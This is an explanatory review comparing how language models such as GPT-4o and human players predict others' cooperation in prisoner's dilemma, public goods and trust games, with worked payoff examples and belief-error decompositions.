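# Optimism and cynicism about others' cooperation in language-model game players, compared with human belief errors

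## Social dilemmas and beliefs about other players

A social dilemma is a situation where each player gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. Economists and psychologists study these dilemmas by having people play simple games for money, and they often ask the players what they expect the others to do. Language models, the programs that write chatbots' replies, can play the same games and answer the same question. Both the model's answer and the other players' actual cooperation are numbers, so researchers can compare them to see whether the model expected too much cooperation or too little.

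Suppose ten language-model players each hold 10 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter triples the pool and divides it equally among all ten, regardless of who contributed. Before deciding, each player predicts the average share of their tokens that the other nine will give. If all ten give everything, each ends with 30 tokens; if nobody gives anything, each keeps 10. A player who gives nothing while the other nine give everything ends with 37, and a player who alone gives everything ends with 3. If one player predicts that the others will give 60 per cent and they give 50, it was too optimistic by ten percentage points. Two separate questions are whether it would have made the same mistake about nine humans and whether the mistake affected how much it gave. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a game with these numbers in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*.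 They applied an existing method to language models, splitting each contribution into a response to what the others did, the effect of the player's mistaken expectations, and what it would have given regardless.

### The games and their payoffs

The smallest social dilemmas have two players. In one of these, the prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each receives R, the reward. If both defect, each receives P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector receives T, the temptation, and the cooperator receives S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and the mathematician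 Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners and a prosecutor.

In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had language models play a prisoner's dilemma with T = 7, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 2. A player gets more by defecting whether the other cooperates (7 instead of 5) or defects (3 instead of 2), yet two defectors get only 3 each, while two cooperators get 5 each. Some definitions also require R to be at least the average of T and S (here 5 against 4.5), since otherwise two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily.

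This argument for defecting holds whatever the other player does, and it requires only that a player know its own payoffs. A player who cares only about points and will never meet the other player again can therefore defect without forming any expectation about what the other will do.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group and lets players cooperate by degrees. In the standard form, which Gächter and Marino Fages (2023), in *Using the Strategy Method and Elicited Beliefs to Explain Group Size*, set out, player i receives

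Uᵢ = e − cᵢ + (α/n) × (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

where e is the number of tokens each player starts with, cᵢ is what player i contributes, α is the number by which the experimenter multiplies the pool, and n is the size of the group. The fraction α/n is the marginal per capita return: what a player gets back from each token it puts in. It has to lie between 1/n and 1. Below 1, a token in the pool returns less to its giver than a token kept. Above 1/n, the group as a whole gets back more than the giver paid. With ten players and a tripled pool the return is 0.3, so each token costs its giver 0.7 and brings the other nine players 2.7 between them. The cost is the same however much the others give, and a player who wants only tokens therefore contributes nothing, again without needing a belief. (The players of Hu and colleagues carry their wealth from one round to the next, so contributions there are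 shares of current wealth, from 0 to 1.)

In the stag hunt, a player's best choice does depend on beliefs about the other player. Two hunters choose separately between hare and stag. In Skyrms's version (*The Stag Hunt*, 2001), a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, a share of a stag is worth 4, and hunting stag alone brings nothing. Neither hunter is tempted to exploit the other, because the best reply to a stag hunter is to hunt stag. But a hunter who thinks the other will hunt stag with probability p expects 4p from stag and 3 from hare, and so should hunt stag only if p is above three quarters. Two hunters who would both prefer to hunt stag together can both choose hare because each underestimates the chance that the other will hunt stag.

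Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something very like this. If both players know which round is the last, both should defect in it, as in a one-shot game. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the last, so they should defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The argument doesn't work without a known last round, and *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) notes that mutual cooperation can then be the best course for a patient player. In an example from Skyrms, the payoffs are T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, and each round has a 0.6 chance of being followed by another, so a game lasts two and a half rounds on average. Players can either always defect or play "trigger", which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects in every later round. The table below gives the expected totals for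 the player in the left-hand column.

| | Other plays trigger | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 7.5 | 4 |
| Always defect | 7 | 5 |

Trigger is now the better reply to trigger, and defection is the better reply to defection. Trigger has the higher expected payoff if the player thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that the other is also playing it. If the chance of another round falls below one half, defection is again best against either strategy. Cooperation therefore requires both a high enough chance of future rounds and enough confidence that the other player will cooperate.

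### Conditional cooperation

Even in the one-shot public goods game, beliefs matter to players who want something besides tokens. A conditional cooperator cooperates more when they expect more cooperation from others. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out that theories in which people give out of altruism, or for the good feeling of giving, predict the same contribution however much others contribute. A free rider's contribution is also fixed, at zero. False beliefs about the group therefore don't change what free riders or steadfast altruists give. But a conditional cooperator who wrongly expects little from others will give little, and others then base their own low expectations partly on that contribution.

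A positive correlation between what people expect others to give and what they give themselves does not establish that they are conditional cooperators, because the choice may influence the belief. A player who has decided to give may assume that others will do the same. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, addressed this problem with a variant of the strategy method, in which players commit in advance to a response for every possible situation. Each participant names one unconditional contribution, then fills in a table of what they would give if the others gave 0 on average, 1, 2, and so on. The experimenter then picks one group member at random, whose table determines that member's contribution, while the others' unconditional contributions stand. Any row of the table may therefore cost the player money. Because the table specifies what the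 others give, the player does not have to guess, and contributions that rise with the others' average show a response to others' giving alone.

Gächter and Marino Fages's ABC approach (attitudes, beliefs and contributions) combines a player's stated belief about what others will give with a table of what the player would give in response to each amount. The table entry for the amount the player expects is the predicted contribution. Someone who gives two tokens for every three that others give, and who expects 6, should give 4. If the player does give 4 in the actual game, attitude and belief together explain the contribution. When a player gives little, the approach can distinguish a cooperative player who is too pessimistic about others from an uncooperative player whose belief is accurate.

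### How a language model plays and states a belief

To have a language model play a game, the experimenter uses a program that puts the rules and the results so far into a prompt, which is the text the model continues. The program reads a choice from the model's reply, computes the payoffs and adds them to the next prompt. The rules can be in ordinary prose, as in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026). De Melo and colleagues presented the prisoner's dilemma as an investment game with a "project green" and a "project blue", so that the labels would not reveal which choice was cooperative, and quizzed the models on the rules before play.

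A model retains nothing from one prompt to the next except what the experimenter includes. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) started a new conversation for every scenario so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. In a repeated game, the experimenter has to put the history in the prompt and decide how much of it to include. Hu and colleagues gave their models the previous round's contributions, or only the average in some groups. Every three rounds, the models also summarised their recent reasoning, and these summaries were included in later prompts.

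Studies differ in who the other players are and in what the model is told about them. The other players may be people, copies of the same model, different models or fixed rules such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. De Melo and colleagues told their models that they faced a "participant from an online pool", when in fact a script made the moves. A prediction based on that description is about people, so a mismatch with the script's moves should not count as an error. Lu and colleagues did not specify who the other participant was, which makes it hard to say what a prediction is about. The players whose behaviour a belief is checked against are its reference group, and a belief error is hard to interpret without knowing whether the prediction was about that group.

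Belief elicitation means asking players what they expect others to do, and the wording differs between experiments. Hu and colleagues had each model predict the others' average contribution, from 0 to 100 per cent. De Melo and colleagues asked before each new round how likely the other player was to choose green, on a scale from −50 ("Likely BLUE") to 50 ("Likely GREEN"). Converting a rating on this scale into a probability requires an assumption. Lu and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees the move. They therefore needed three beliefs, which may differ widely in accuracy: how often others cooperate when moving first, how often they return cooperation, and how often they cooperate after a defection.

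Experimenters can pay human players to guess accurately what others will do. Schuch, Nhim and Richter (2025), in *Coordinating on good and bad outcomes in threshold games*, gave Cambodian farmers and fishers 1,000 riel, about 25 US cents, for guessing their partners' joint contribution exactly. Language models can't be given a comparable incentive. De Melo and colleagues repeated to their models the cash lottery instructions from an earlier study with people, though a model could gain nothing by winning. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) lists the absence of money and social consequences among the limits of comparing models with people. A model's stated belief is therefore text produced on request, much like its choice. When a model gives both in one reply, it writes the second with the first already in its context, and this alone could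 make them agree. If experimenters don't ask for the belief, however, they can only guess at it from the choice.

### Belief error and strategic deviation

Write A for the average share that the other players actually contribute, E for the share that the player expects them to contribute, and c for the player's own share. The belief error is E − A. A positive error is optimism and a negative one cynicism. Psychologists have names for some particular patterns of error, among them false consensus (overestimating how many others share one's own choice or opinion) and pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately reject a norm but follow it in public, each believing that the others support it. The strategic deviation is c − E, the player's own contribution minus the one it expects from others. Together they give

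c = A + (E − A) + (c − E)

or, in words, own contribution = others' actual contribution + belief error + strategic deviation.

Suppose that the other players give 0.50 on average, and that a player expects them to give 0.60 but gives 0.40 itself. Its belief error is +0.10 and its strategic deviation is −0.20, so its contribution is 0.50 + 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.40. The player was somewhat optimistic and gave less than it expected from others. If it had given the same 0.40 but stated an expectation of 0.30, its belief error would have been −0.20 and its strategic deviation +0.10. It would then have appeared cynical about others but willing to give more than it expected from them. The two descriptions differ only because the stated beliefs differ.

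The equation is an accounting identity. E appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and the sum is correct even if the model produced its "belief" at random. The belief error of +0.10 therefore does not measure how much optimism raised the contribution. Measuring that would require correcting the belief and observing the new contribution. Three players with this same decomposition could respond differently when told that the others give 0.50. A player who always gives 0.20 less than it expects from others would drop to 0.30, one who gives two tokens for every three it expects would drop to 0.33, and one who always gives 0.40 would not change.

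The strategic deviation also needs careful interpretation, because its zero point is a choice. Hu and colleagues adapted the measure from Schuch and colleagues, who had farmers play a threshold game. Three players with six banknotes each had to put at least nine between them into a common fund, or lose what they had put in and miss a bonus. The best reply in that game depends on what the others give, so a player who expects five notes from the two partners should add four. Schuch and colleagues measured deviation from that best reply. In the ordinary public goods game the best reply is always zero, so the deviation would equal the contribution. Hu and colleagues replaced the best reply with the player's expectation, which makes one-for-one matching the neutral point. They read a positive deviation as conditional altruism and a negative one as free-riding, but a complete free rider who expects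 nothing from anyone has a deviation of zero, and a conditional cooperator who matches two thirds of what they expect from others has a negative one.

When the other players give nothing, any error in predicting their contributions counts as optimism, and when they give everything, any error counts as cynicism. A model that answered 50 per cent to every question would therefore look optimistic about defectors and cynical about cooperators without having a view of either. Averaging across players can also hide errors, since errors of +0.30 and −0.30 average to zero even though neither player is accurate. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the other player either cooperates or defects, so a forecast of 60 per cent can only be checked against the rate of cooperation over many rounds or many players.

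Optimism in this sense means expecting others to cooperate, and a player can be more optimistic about the group while expecting a lower payoff. In the ten-player game, a player who keeps all 10 tokens and expects the others to give half of theirs expects to end up with 23.5 tokens. A player who gives all 10 and expects the others to give 70 per cent expects to end up with 21.9.

Trust can be a belief or a disposition. Skyrms writes that the stag hunters need "a measure of trust", and in that game this can mean the belief that the other hunter is more than 75 per cent likely to come along. As a disposition, trust is a readiness to depend on others, and it can lead a hunter to go for the stag knowing that the chance is only 60 per cent. That hunter has made no belief error if 60 per cent of hunters do turn up. Similarly, a high expectation is optimistic only if it exceeds the actual rate of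 cooperation. A player who expects 90 per cent of a group to cooperate, when 95 per cent do, is slightly cynical by this measure.

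## How well people predict each other's cooperation

People both overestimate and underestimate each other's cooperation. In public goods games with several rounds, players mostly expect the group to give more than it does. In trust games, where one player hands money to a stranger who may return some of it or keep it all, players expect far fewer strangers to return money than actually do. Because there is no single human error, a comparison with a language model has to match the game, the stage of play and the feedback that players get.

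### Optimism while contributions fall

Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, recorded both beliefs and contributions. They put 140 students in Zurich into groups of four for ten rounds and reshuffled the groups before every round. Each student had 20 tokens per round and received 0.4 tokens for every token the group contributed. Before learning the group's total, students stated what they expected the other three to give on average and earned a small bonus if they were close. The same students also filled in a strategy-method table. Half the sessions began with the table and half ended with it, and the order made no detectable difference to the answers.

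Contributions fell in all six sessions. Beliefs fell too, but stayed above contributions almost throughout. In straight-line fits to the two series, the average belief was 9.2 tokens in round 2, while the average contribution was 7.1. By round 10, the average belief was 3.1 and the average contribution was 2.0. The students were too optimistic by about two tokens early on and by about one at the end.

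Because the students were predicting one another, they gave the same amount on average as "the others" did. Their average strategic deviation was therefore their average belief error with the sign reversed, or about −2.1 tokens in round 2. The same is true of any group in which every member predicts the rest, so average optimism and an average shortfall in giving are a single measurement and count as one finding. The Zurich students gave less than they expected from others and did not allow for the others doing the same.

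In their tables, most students were far from matching others token for token. Fischbacher and Gächter classed 55 per cent as conditional cooperators and 23 per cent as free riders. On average, a student would give 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 for each token the others gave, or about 5.2 tokens if the others gave 10. In the ten rounds of actual play, the students gave somewhat more than their tables implied, but less than they said they expected others to give.

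Their beliefs followed a simple rule from one round to the next:

new belief = 0.415 × others' last contribution + 0.569 × own last belief + 0.118

The two weights add up to almost one, so the new belief is roughly an average of the old belief and the latest evidence, with more weight on the old belief. Suppose the others give an average of 8 tokens in round 1, 7 in round 2 and 6 in round 3, and a player correctly expects 8 in round 1. The table compares this player with one who expects each round to repeat the previous one.

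| Round | Others give | Belief under the rule | Error | Belief if expecting a repeat | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8.00 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 7.99 | +0.99 | 8 | +1 |
| 3 | 6 | 7.57 | +1.57 | 7 | +1 |

The round 3 belief is 0.415 × 7 + 0.569 × 7.99 + 0.118, or about 7.57. A player who expects others to repeat their last contribution is one round behind. A player who averages that contribution with their own earlier belief falls further behind each round, until the error levels off at about 2.4 times the fall per round (1 divided by 0.415). The students' contributions fell by about 0.64 tokens a round, which implies a lasting error of about 1.5 tokens, close to the average gap of 1.6 between the two fitted lines.

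This lag cannot explain optimism in round 1, when players have only the beliefs they brought with them. If contributions rose, the same lag would leave beliefs too low and make players look cynical. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, it would make players too optimistic when cooperation collapses near the end, unless they expected the collapse.

Fischbacher and Gächter found that belief updating did little to cause the decline in contributions, so disappointed optimism explains little of it. When they simulated players who updated by the estimated rule but matched their beliefs exactly, contributions stayed near the starting level of eight tokens. When the simulated players instead contributed as the students' tables and choices implied, contributions fell much as they had in the laboratory. A third simulation kept the students' tables but had players expect a repeat of the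 last round, and contributions fell much faster than in the laboratory. Slow updating therefore seems to have kept cooperation higher for a while. Wolff, in *If I Don't Trust Your Preferences, I Won't Follow Mine*, interprets the same experiment as showing that participants' beliefs were overly optimistic and poorly updated. The two interpretations are compatible, because participants' beliefs could have been wrong in these ways without causing the decline.

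### Cynicism about whether strangers repay trust

*Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, describes a trust game in which a player receives $5 and can keep it or hand it to an anonymous partner. If the player hands it over, the experimenter raises it to $20, and the partner either returns $10 or keeps everything. The two have no further contact. A partner who cares only about money will keep the $20, so a player who expects the partner to be purely self-interested should keep the $5.

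In two studies published in 2009, Fetchenhauer and Dunning asked players how likely their partner was to return the money. The average answers were 45 per cent and 59 per cent, but 79 per cent and 90 per cent of partners chose to return it. The belief errors, −34 and −31 percentage points, were proportionally far larger than the Zurich students' optimism.

But partners' honesty varies between samples, and the size of the error varies with it. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, later put the same $5 choice to 77 Cornell students in the partner's role, and only 62 per cent said they would return the money. At that rate, people who expected 59 per cent would be nearly right, and people who expected 45 per cent would be moderately cynical. A difference of 30 points is therefore typical of only some samples.

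These players trusted more often than their beliefs warranted. The researchers also asked players what chance of winning they would need to gamble $5 to win $10, and the average answers were 62 and 75 per cent. By that standard, only 30 per cent of players were confident enough in their partner to hand over the money, yet 64 per cent did so in one study and 56 per cent in the other. Dunning and colleagues attribute the excess to a social norm. In their account, players feel they ought not to keep the money because doing so would imply that their partner is dishonest. In a test of this idea, the partner had to decide by flipping a coin, so players could keep the money without implying anything about the partner's character. The share who handed it over fell from 67 to 44 per cent, even though the coin slightly improved their odds.

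Most of these players trusted despite stating cynical beliefs, so their choices alone would have made them look like optimists. The result also means that beliefs can have only a limited effect on choices in this game. In their 2011 experiment, Fetchenhauer and Dunning truthfully told players that the chance of getting money back was either 46 or 80 per cent, and offered a lottery with the same odds. The higher chance raised the share who took the lottery from 28.6 to 77.5 per cent, but had a significantly smaller effect on the decision to trust.

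Evidence from outside the laboratory points the same way but is harder to interpret. In Jeremy Dean's *The Trust Gap*, a psychologist's summary of this research, people rate strangers as more selfish and less helpful than they really are, and they overestimate the selfishness even of their loved ones. To call such a rating wrong, a researcher needs to know how people really behave, and many studies rely on what people report about themselves. Sternal (2025), in *Interpreting cynical beliefs about others*, tested what happens when participants predict such reports. Reminding them that others might misreport raised their predictions of others' stated climate and health behaviour by 0.33 standard deviations. Some of the apparent cynics had probably been predicting what people do, while the researchers compared their answers with what people say they do. This objection does not apply to the trust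 games, where the benchmark is a choice about real money. It does apply to any test that compares a model's prediction with survey answers. (Misjudged climate norms belong to the discussion of pluralistic ignorance below.)

### Feedback that arrives only after trusting

One reason people may stay too cynical, even when most strangers repay trust, is that they mostly learn about the strangers they do trust. Suppose 80 per cent of partners would return the money, and 100 players each trust one stranger. Twenty lose their money. If those twenty stop trusting, they never find out that four in five of the partners they turn away would have returned it. Players who are too optimistic do get corrected, because they keep trusting and occasionally lose money.

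Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010), in *Why So Cynical?*, tested this explanation by controlling what players learned. Participants watched short videos of other people and decided whether to trust each one in a trust game. Some learned a person's choice only if they had trusted that person, some always learned it, and some never did. According to Dean's summary, 120 participants judged 56 videos. They expected 52 per cent of the people in the videos to return money, but 80 per cent did. Participants who always learned the choice raised their estimate to 71 per cent and trusted about 70 per cent of the time. Full feedback thus reduced the error from −28 to −9 percentage points.

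The experiment shows that one-sided feedback can keep cynicism going. It is weaker evidence about where the cynicism comes from, because participants with no feedback were also more cynical than those with full feedback. They must have brought low expectations with them, perhaps from years of one-sided feedback outside the laboratory. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* reports another explanation, from error management theory, in which people underestimate strangers because misplaced trust is the worse mistake. The two explanations are compatible, because a cautious person trusts less and so sees less evidence that the caution was unnecessary.

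Bad expectations can also make people learn less from the evidence they get. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, a meta-analysis, combined 100 effects from 32 experiments in which participants had or lacked prior information about a partner's trustworthiness or morality. How often the partner returned money had a weaker effect on learning when the prior information was negative. So even a player who keeps trusting may take longer to discover that a partner with a bad reputation is reliable.

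### Predictions about different groups and rules

People can misjudge how much others cooperate and still be right about which groups cooperate more. Weber, Schulz and colleagues (2023) ran one-shot public goods games in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey for *The Behavioral Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation across Culturally Diverse Societies*. Participants in Morocco and Turkey contributed less than those in the United States and Britain, mostly because they expected others to give less. Participants in all four countries were similarly willing to match others' contributions.

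Kim, Putterman and Zhang, in *Trust, Beliefs and Cooperation*, changed expectations within a single population. Their participants first played a trust game in both roles, then decided how much to contribute in each of five differently composed groups, without feedback in between. One group was random. The experimenters described the other four as relatively high or low in either trust or trustworthiness, based on the trust game. Participants expected more from groups high in either quality and gave more to them, although the descriptions contained only rankings, not amounts. It was reasonable to expect more from these groups, since people who had sent or returned more in the trust game were more likely to be conditional cooperators or altruists.

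Participants are worse at predicting how unfamiliar rules will affect cooperation. Dertwinkel-Kalt, Eulenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Erroneous Beliefs Impede the Implementation of Cooperation-Inducing Mechanisms*, described two public goods games to online participants, one with a mechanism that induces cooperation and one without it. The participants were too optimistic about cooperation without the mechanism and too pessimistic about cooperation with it, so most preferred the game without it. After the researchers told them what players had earned in each game, most preferred the game with the mechanism.

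The way a game is presented also affects people's expectations less than their behaviour. Dunning and colleagues had students play two games with the same payoffs, ten to fifteen minutes apart. In the trust game, a player decided whether to trust a partner, who then decided whether to honour the trust. In the simultaneous game, both players chose at the same time between options with neutral labels. In one study, students expected 44 per cent of partners to cooperate in the trust game and 39 per cent in the simultaneous game. In a second study, they expected 49 and 34 per cent. Their own choices differed much more between the games. In the first study, 63 per cent trusted their partner, but only 31 per cent took the corresponding risk in the simultaneous game. In the second, the figures were 56 and 36 per cent.

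The students' expectations of 39 and 34 per cent are close to the cooperation rates of 31 and 36 per cent, but this is poor evidence that people predict cooperation accurately. The game was not symmetric, and the expectations concern the partner's role, while the rates describe the students' own. It was also not a true prisoner's dilemma, as the researchers note, because a player with a cooperative partner earned more by cooperating. The comparison is still good evidence that framing changes choices more than beliefs.

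### Why the errors differ in sign

The table below puts the main results on one scale. The public goods figures come from the fitted lines and are shares of the 20 tokens. The trust game figures are the percentage of partners who return money.

| Game | Expected | Actual | Belief error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, 2009, first study | 45 | 79 | −34 |
| Trust game, 2009, second study | 59 | 90 | −31 |
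| Trust game with videos | 52 | 80 | −28 |
| Trust game with videos, full feedback | 71 | 80 | −9 |
| Public goods game, round 2 | 46 | 35 | +11 |
| Public goods game, round 10 | 16 | 10 | +6 |

People underestimated cooperation where it was common and overestimated it where it was rare, as did the participants who misjudged the cooperation-inducing mechanism. This is possibly because people adjust too little for the particular game, so their predictions stay closer to the middle than behaviour does. The Zurich students' beliefs fell from 46 to 16 per cent as contributions fell, so they clearly did better than a constant answer of 50 per cent, which would produce the same pattern of over- and underestimates. But adjusting too little could still explain part of the contrast between games.

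People are also predicting different acts in the two games. In the trust game, a partner decides after someone has taken a risk on them, and many people feel obliged to reciprocate. In the public goods game, contributors decide without knowing what anyone else has done. People may underestimate how strongly others feel the obligation to reciprocate and overestimate how much others will give without it. None of these experiments isolates that explanation, because the games also differ in their payoffs and feedback.

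The feedback people get is consistent with their being too optimistic in public goods games and too cynical in trust games. Members of a public goods group see the total whether or not they gave anything, so a cynic learns as much as an optimist. Their beliefs stay too high because the total keeps falling and they adjust too slowly. In most trust games, players make a single decision, and outside the laboratory people hear mainly about those they trusted, so a cynic has less chance to learn.

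Paying people for accurate predictions does not seem to reduce their errors much. The Zurich students were optimistic even though they earned a bonus for good predictions, and the participants in *Why So Cynical?* underestimated others' cooperation whether or not the researchers paid them for accuracy. This helps comparisons with language models, which nobody can pay, because the human errors don't come merely from having no reason to answer carefully.

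Another possible explanation is that people think badly of others to excuse their own selfishness. *On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs* (2019) tested this with a game in which a player could take money from an opponent to stop the opponent from doing harm later. It compared the beliefs of players who could gain by taking, and so had a reason to believe the worst, with those of neutral third parties. In the first experiment, the two groups' beliefs did not differ. This result is evidence against the explanation in that game, but players who keep their money in a trust game might still reason this way.

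### What a model would have to show

A model that is optimistic in a public goods game and cynical in a trust game does not yet resemble people, since a constant answer of 50 per cent would do as well. Nor would it be enough for the model's beliefs to predict its choices perfectly. Wolff found that people often fail to choose the best response to their own stated beliefs. Participants with stable preferences who doubted that others' preferences were stable, about a quarter of the sample, did so less than half the time. The human results suggest more demanding tests:

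- **Lagged updating.** The model's belief moves only part of the way towards the latest evidence. It is too high while cooperation falls and too low while cooperation rises.
- **Cynicism about repaid trust.** Asked about people in a one-shot trust game, the model expects clearly fewer of them to return money than do so in a matched human sample.
- **Sensitivity to missing feedback.** That cynicism shrinks when the model also learns what the people it declined to trust would have done.
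- **Under-adjustment to rules.** The model expects too much cooperation without a mechanism that supports it and too little with one, while its predictions still move in the right direction.
- **Attention to the reference group.** Its expectations rise when it learns that the group is more trusting or trustworthy than others.
- **A loose link between belief and choice.** The model gives less than it expects from others in a public goods game, and trusts more often than its stated odds would justify in a trust game.
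- **Projection.** Its expectations lean towards its own choice, as they do in people who show false consensus.

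## What language models expect of human players

The economists Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger had 112 people play three kinds of game and guess how many of the other participants would make each choice. Lu and colleagues gave the same games and questions to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. GPT-4o predicted far more cooperation than the human participants had shown, but far less than it showed in its own play. It was therefore too optimistic if it was predicting people, but not if it was predicting players that behave as it does.

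### The same games for people and GPT-4o

The three games were a trust game, a sequential prisoner's dilemma (where the second player sees the first player's move) and an ultimatum game. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers an equal or an unequal split of some points. The other player can reject an unequal offer, which leaves both with 10 points. Each game had six versions with different payoffs. Players were equally likely to be assigned either role, so everyone stated a choice for both.

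Lu and colleagues ran 50 sessions of 18 scenarios. GPT-4o had to reply with a row of numbers giving its choices and then its guesses, in at most 20 characters, which left no room to reason in writing. The researchers discarded the 3.2 per cent of replies that broke the format. The table shows averages over the six versions of each game. A choice of 0.30 means 30 per cent of players made it, and a belief of 0.33 means players expected 33 per cent of the others to make it.

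| Decision | People's choices | People's beliefs | GPT-4o's choices | GPT-4o's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma: cooperate when moving first | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| Dilemma: return cooperation | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Dilemma: cooperate after a defection | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Trust game: invest | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Trust game: repay | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
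| Ultimatum game: offer an equal split | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Ultimatum game: accept an unequal offer | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.63 |

The human participants predicted one another's behaviour to within 8 percentage points on every question, while GPT-4o's predictions were off by 10 to 36 points. GPT-4o expected nearly twice as many people to repay an investment as actually did, whereas people in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's trust games were too cynical about others. Lu and colleagues' trust game figures deserve some caution because the prompt they print for that game contradicts itself. It states that the second player has no decision to make if the first chooses LEFT, but then lists payoffs for the second player's decision after LEFT.

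GPT-4o's beliefs also barely changed with the payoffs. Across the six versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the share of people who returned cooperation ranged from 15 to 50 per cent. Participants' average belief about this share ranged from 20 to 41 per cent, while GPT-4o's ranged only from 63 to 69 per cent. GPT-4o overestimated the share by 48 points in the version where people returned cooperation least often and by 18 points in the version where they did so most often.

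Errors of this size could substantially reduce a player's score. In the version with T = 90, R = 55, P = 20 and S = 10, GPT-4o predicted that 68 per cent of players would return cooperation. A first mover who believed that would expect 0.68 × 55 + 0.32 × 10 = 40.6 points from cooperating. Only 20 per cent of people returned cooperation in that version, so cooperating first would have earned 0.20 × 55 + 0.80 × 10 = 19 points on average, compared with about 24 for defecting first.

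### Whom the belief is about

GPT-4o predicted that 53 per cent of first movers would cooperate. Among people, 30 per cent did, so the belief error was +0.23. In GPT-4o's own runs, 97 per cent did, so the error was −0.44. The prediction was therefore optimistic about people and, by a wider margin, cynical about copies of GPT-4o.

It is unclear which of these is the real error, because the prompt requests the percentage of "the other subjects" who will choose each option without identifying those subjects. The mentions of anonymity, private payment and 50 cents a point suit an experiment with people. But the prompt also addresses GPT-4o as one of the subjects, and in the original experiment the other subjects were the same kind of player as the person reading the instructions. Reading "the other subjects" as people is probably more natural, since text about such experiments is nearly always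 about people, but whether GPT-4o did so is a guess.

Lu and colleagues treat the gap between GPT-4o's choices and its beliefs about others' choices as a sign of inconsistent reasoning. That conclusion follows only if the other subjects are copies of GPT-4o, because someone who nearly always cooperates can consistently expect half of all strangers to defect.

| Belief about others | Error if they are people | Error if they are copies |
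|---|---|---|
| Cooperate when moving first | +0.23 | −0.44 |
| Return cooperation | +0.36 | −0.31 |
| Cooperate after a defection | +0.27 | +0.31 |
| Invest | +0.15 | −0.38 |
| Repay | +0.31 | −0.31 |
| Offer an equal split | +0.10 | −0.35 |
| Accept an unequal offer | −0.28 | −0.29 |

Five of GPT-4o's seven errors change direction depending on whether its beliefs are compared with the behaviour of people or of its own copies. The other two are in the same direction for both groups. GPT-4o expected a third of players to cooperate with someone who had just defected, but almost no people or copies did. It expected 63 per cent to accept an unequal offer, but more than 90 per cent of each group accepted.

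A mixed group of people and copies would not explain all of GPT-4o's estimates. If about a third of the other subjects were copies, 53 per cent of first movers would cooperate, as GPT-4o estimated. But the rate in a mixed group has to lie between the rate for people and the rate for copies, and no mixture of the two would cooperate after a defection 33 per cent of the time, or accept unequal offers only 63 per cent of the time.

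Whether a forecast of cooperation is optimistic or cynical depends on the conditions of play as well as the kind of player. In the human data that *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* uses as its benchmark, people cooperated in 56.1 per cent of decisions when they kept the same partner and in 28.5 per cent when partners changed. A forecast of 53 per cent for that experiment would have been about 3 points too low for people with fixed partners and almost 25 points too high for people with changing ones.

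### Answers pulled towards the middle of the scale

GPT-4o's errors might have little to do with cooperation, since any answers that stay close to 50 per cent overstate rare behaviour and understate common behaviour. A simple version of this account is

belief = 0.5 + k × (true rate − 0.5)

where k is 1 for a perfectly accurate respondent and 0 for one who always answers 50 per cent.

The account fits the two beliefs that were wrong about both people and copies. With k = 0.35, it predicts a belief of 0.35 for cooperation after a defection and 0.64 for accepting an unequal offer, and GPT-4o stated 0.33 and 0.63. But a pull towards 0.50 cannot explain a belief on the opposite side of 0.50 from the true rate. Only 31 per cent of people returned cooperation, so the account predicts a belief below 0.50, but GPT-4o stated 0.67. The table applies the same k to all seven questions.

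| Decision | People's choices | Belief predicted by the pull | GPT-4o's belief | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate when moving first | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.53 | +0.10 |
| Return cooperation | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.67 | +0.24 |
| Cooperate after a defection | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.33 | −0.02 |
| Invest | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.59 | +0.11 |
| Repay | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.64 | +0.20 |
| Offer an equal split | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.61 | +0.11 |
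| Accept an unequal offer | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.63 | −0.01 |

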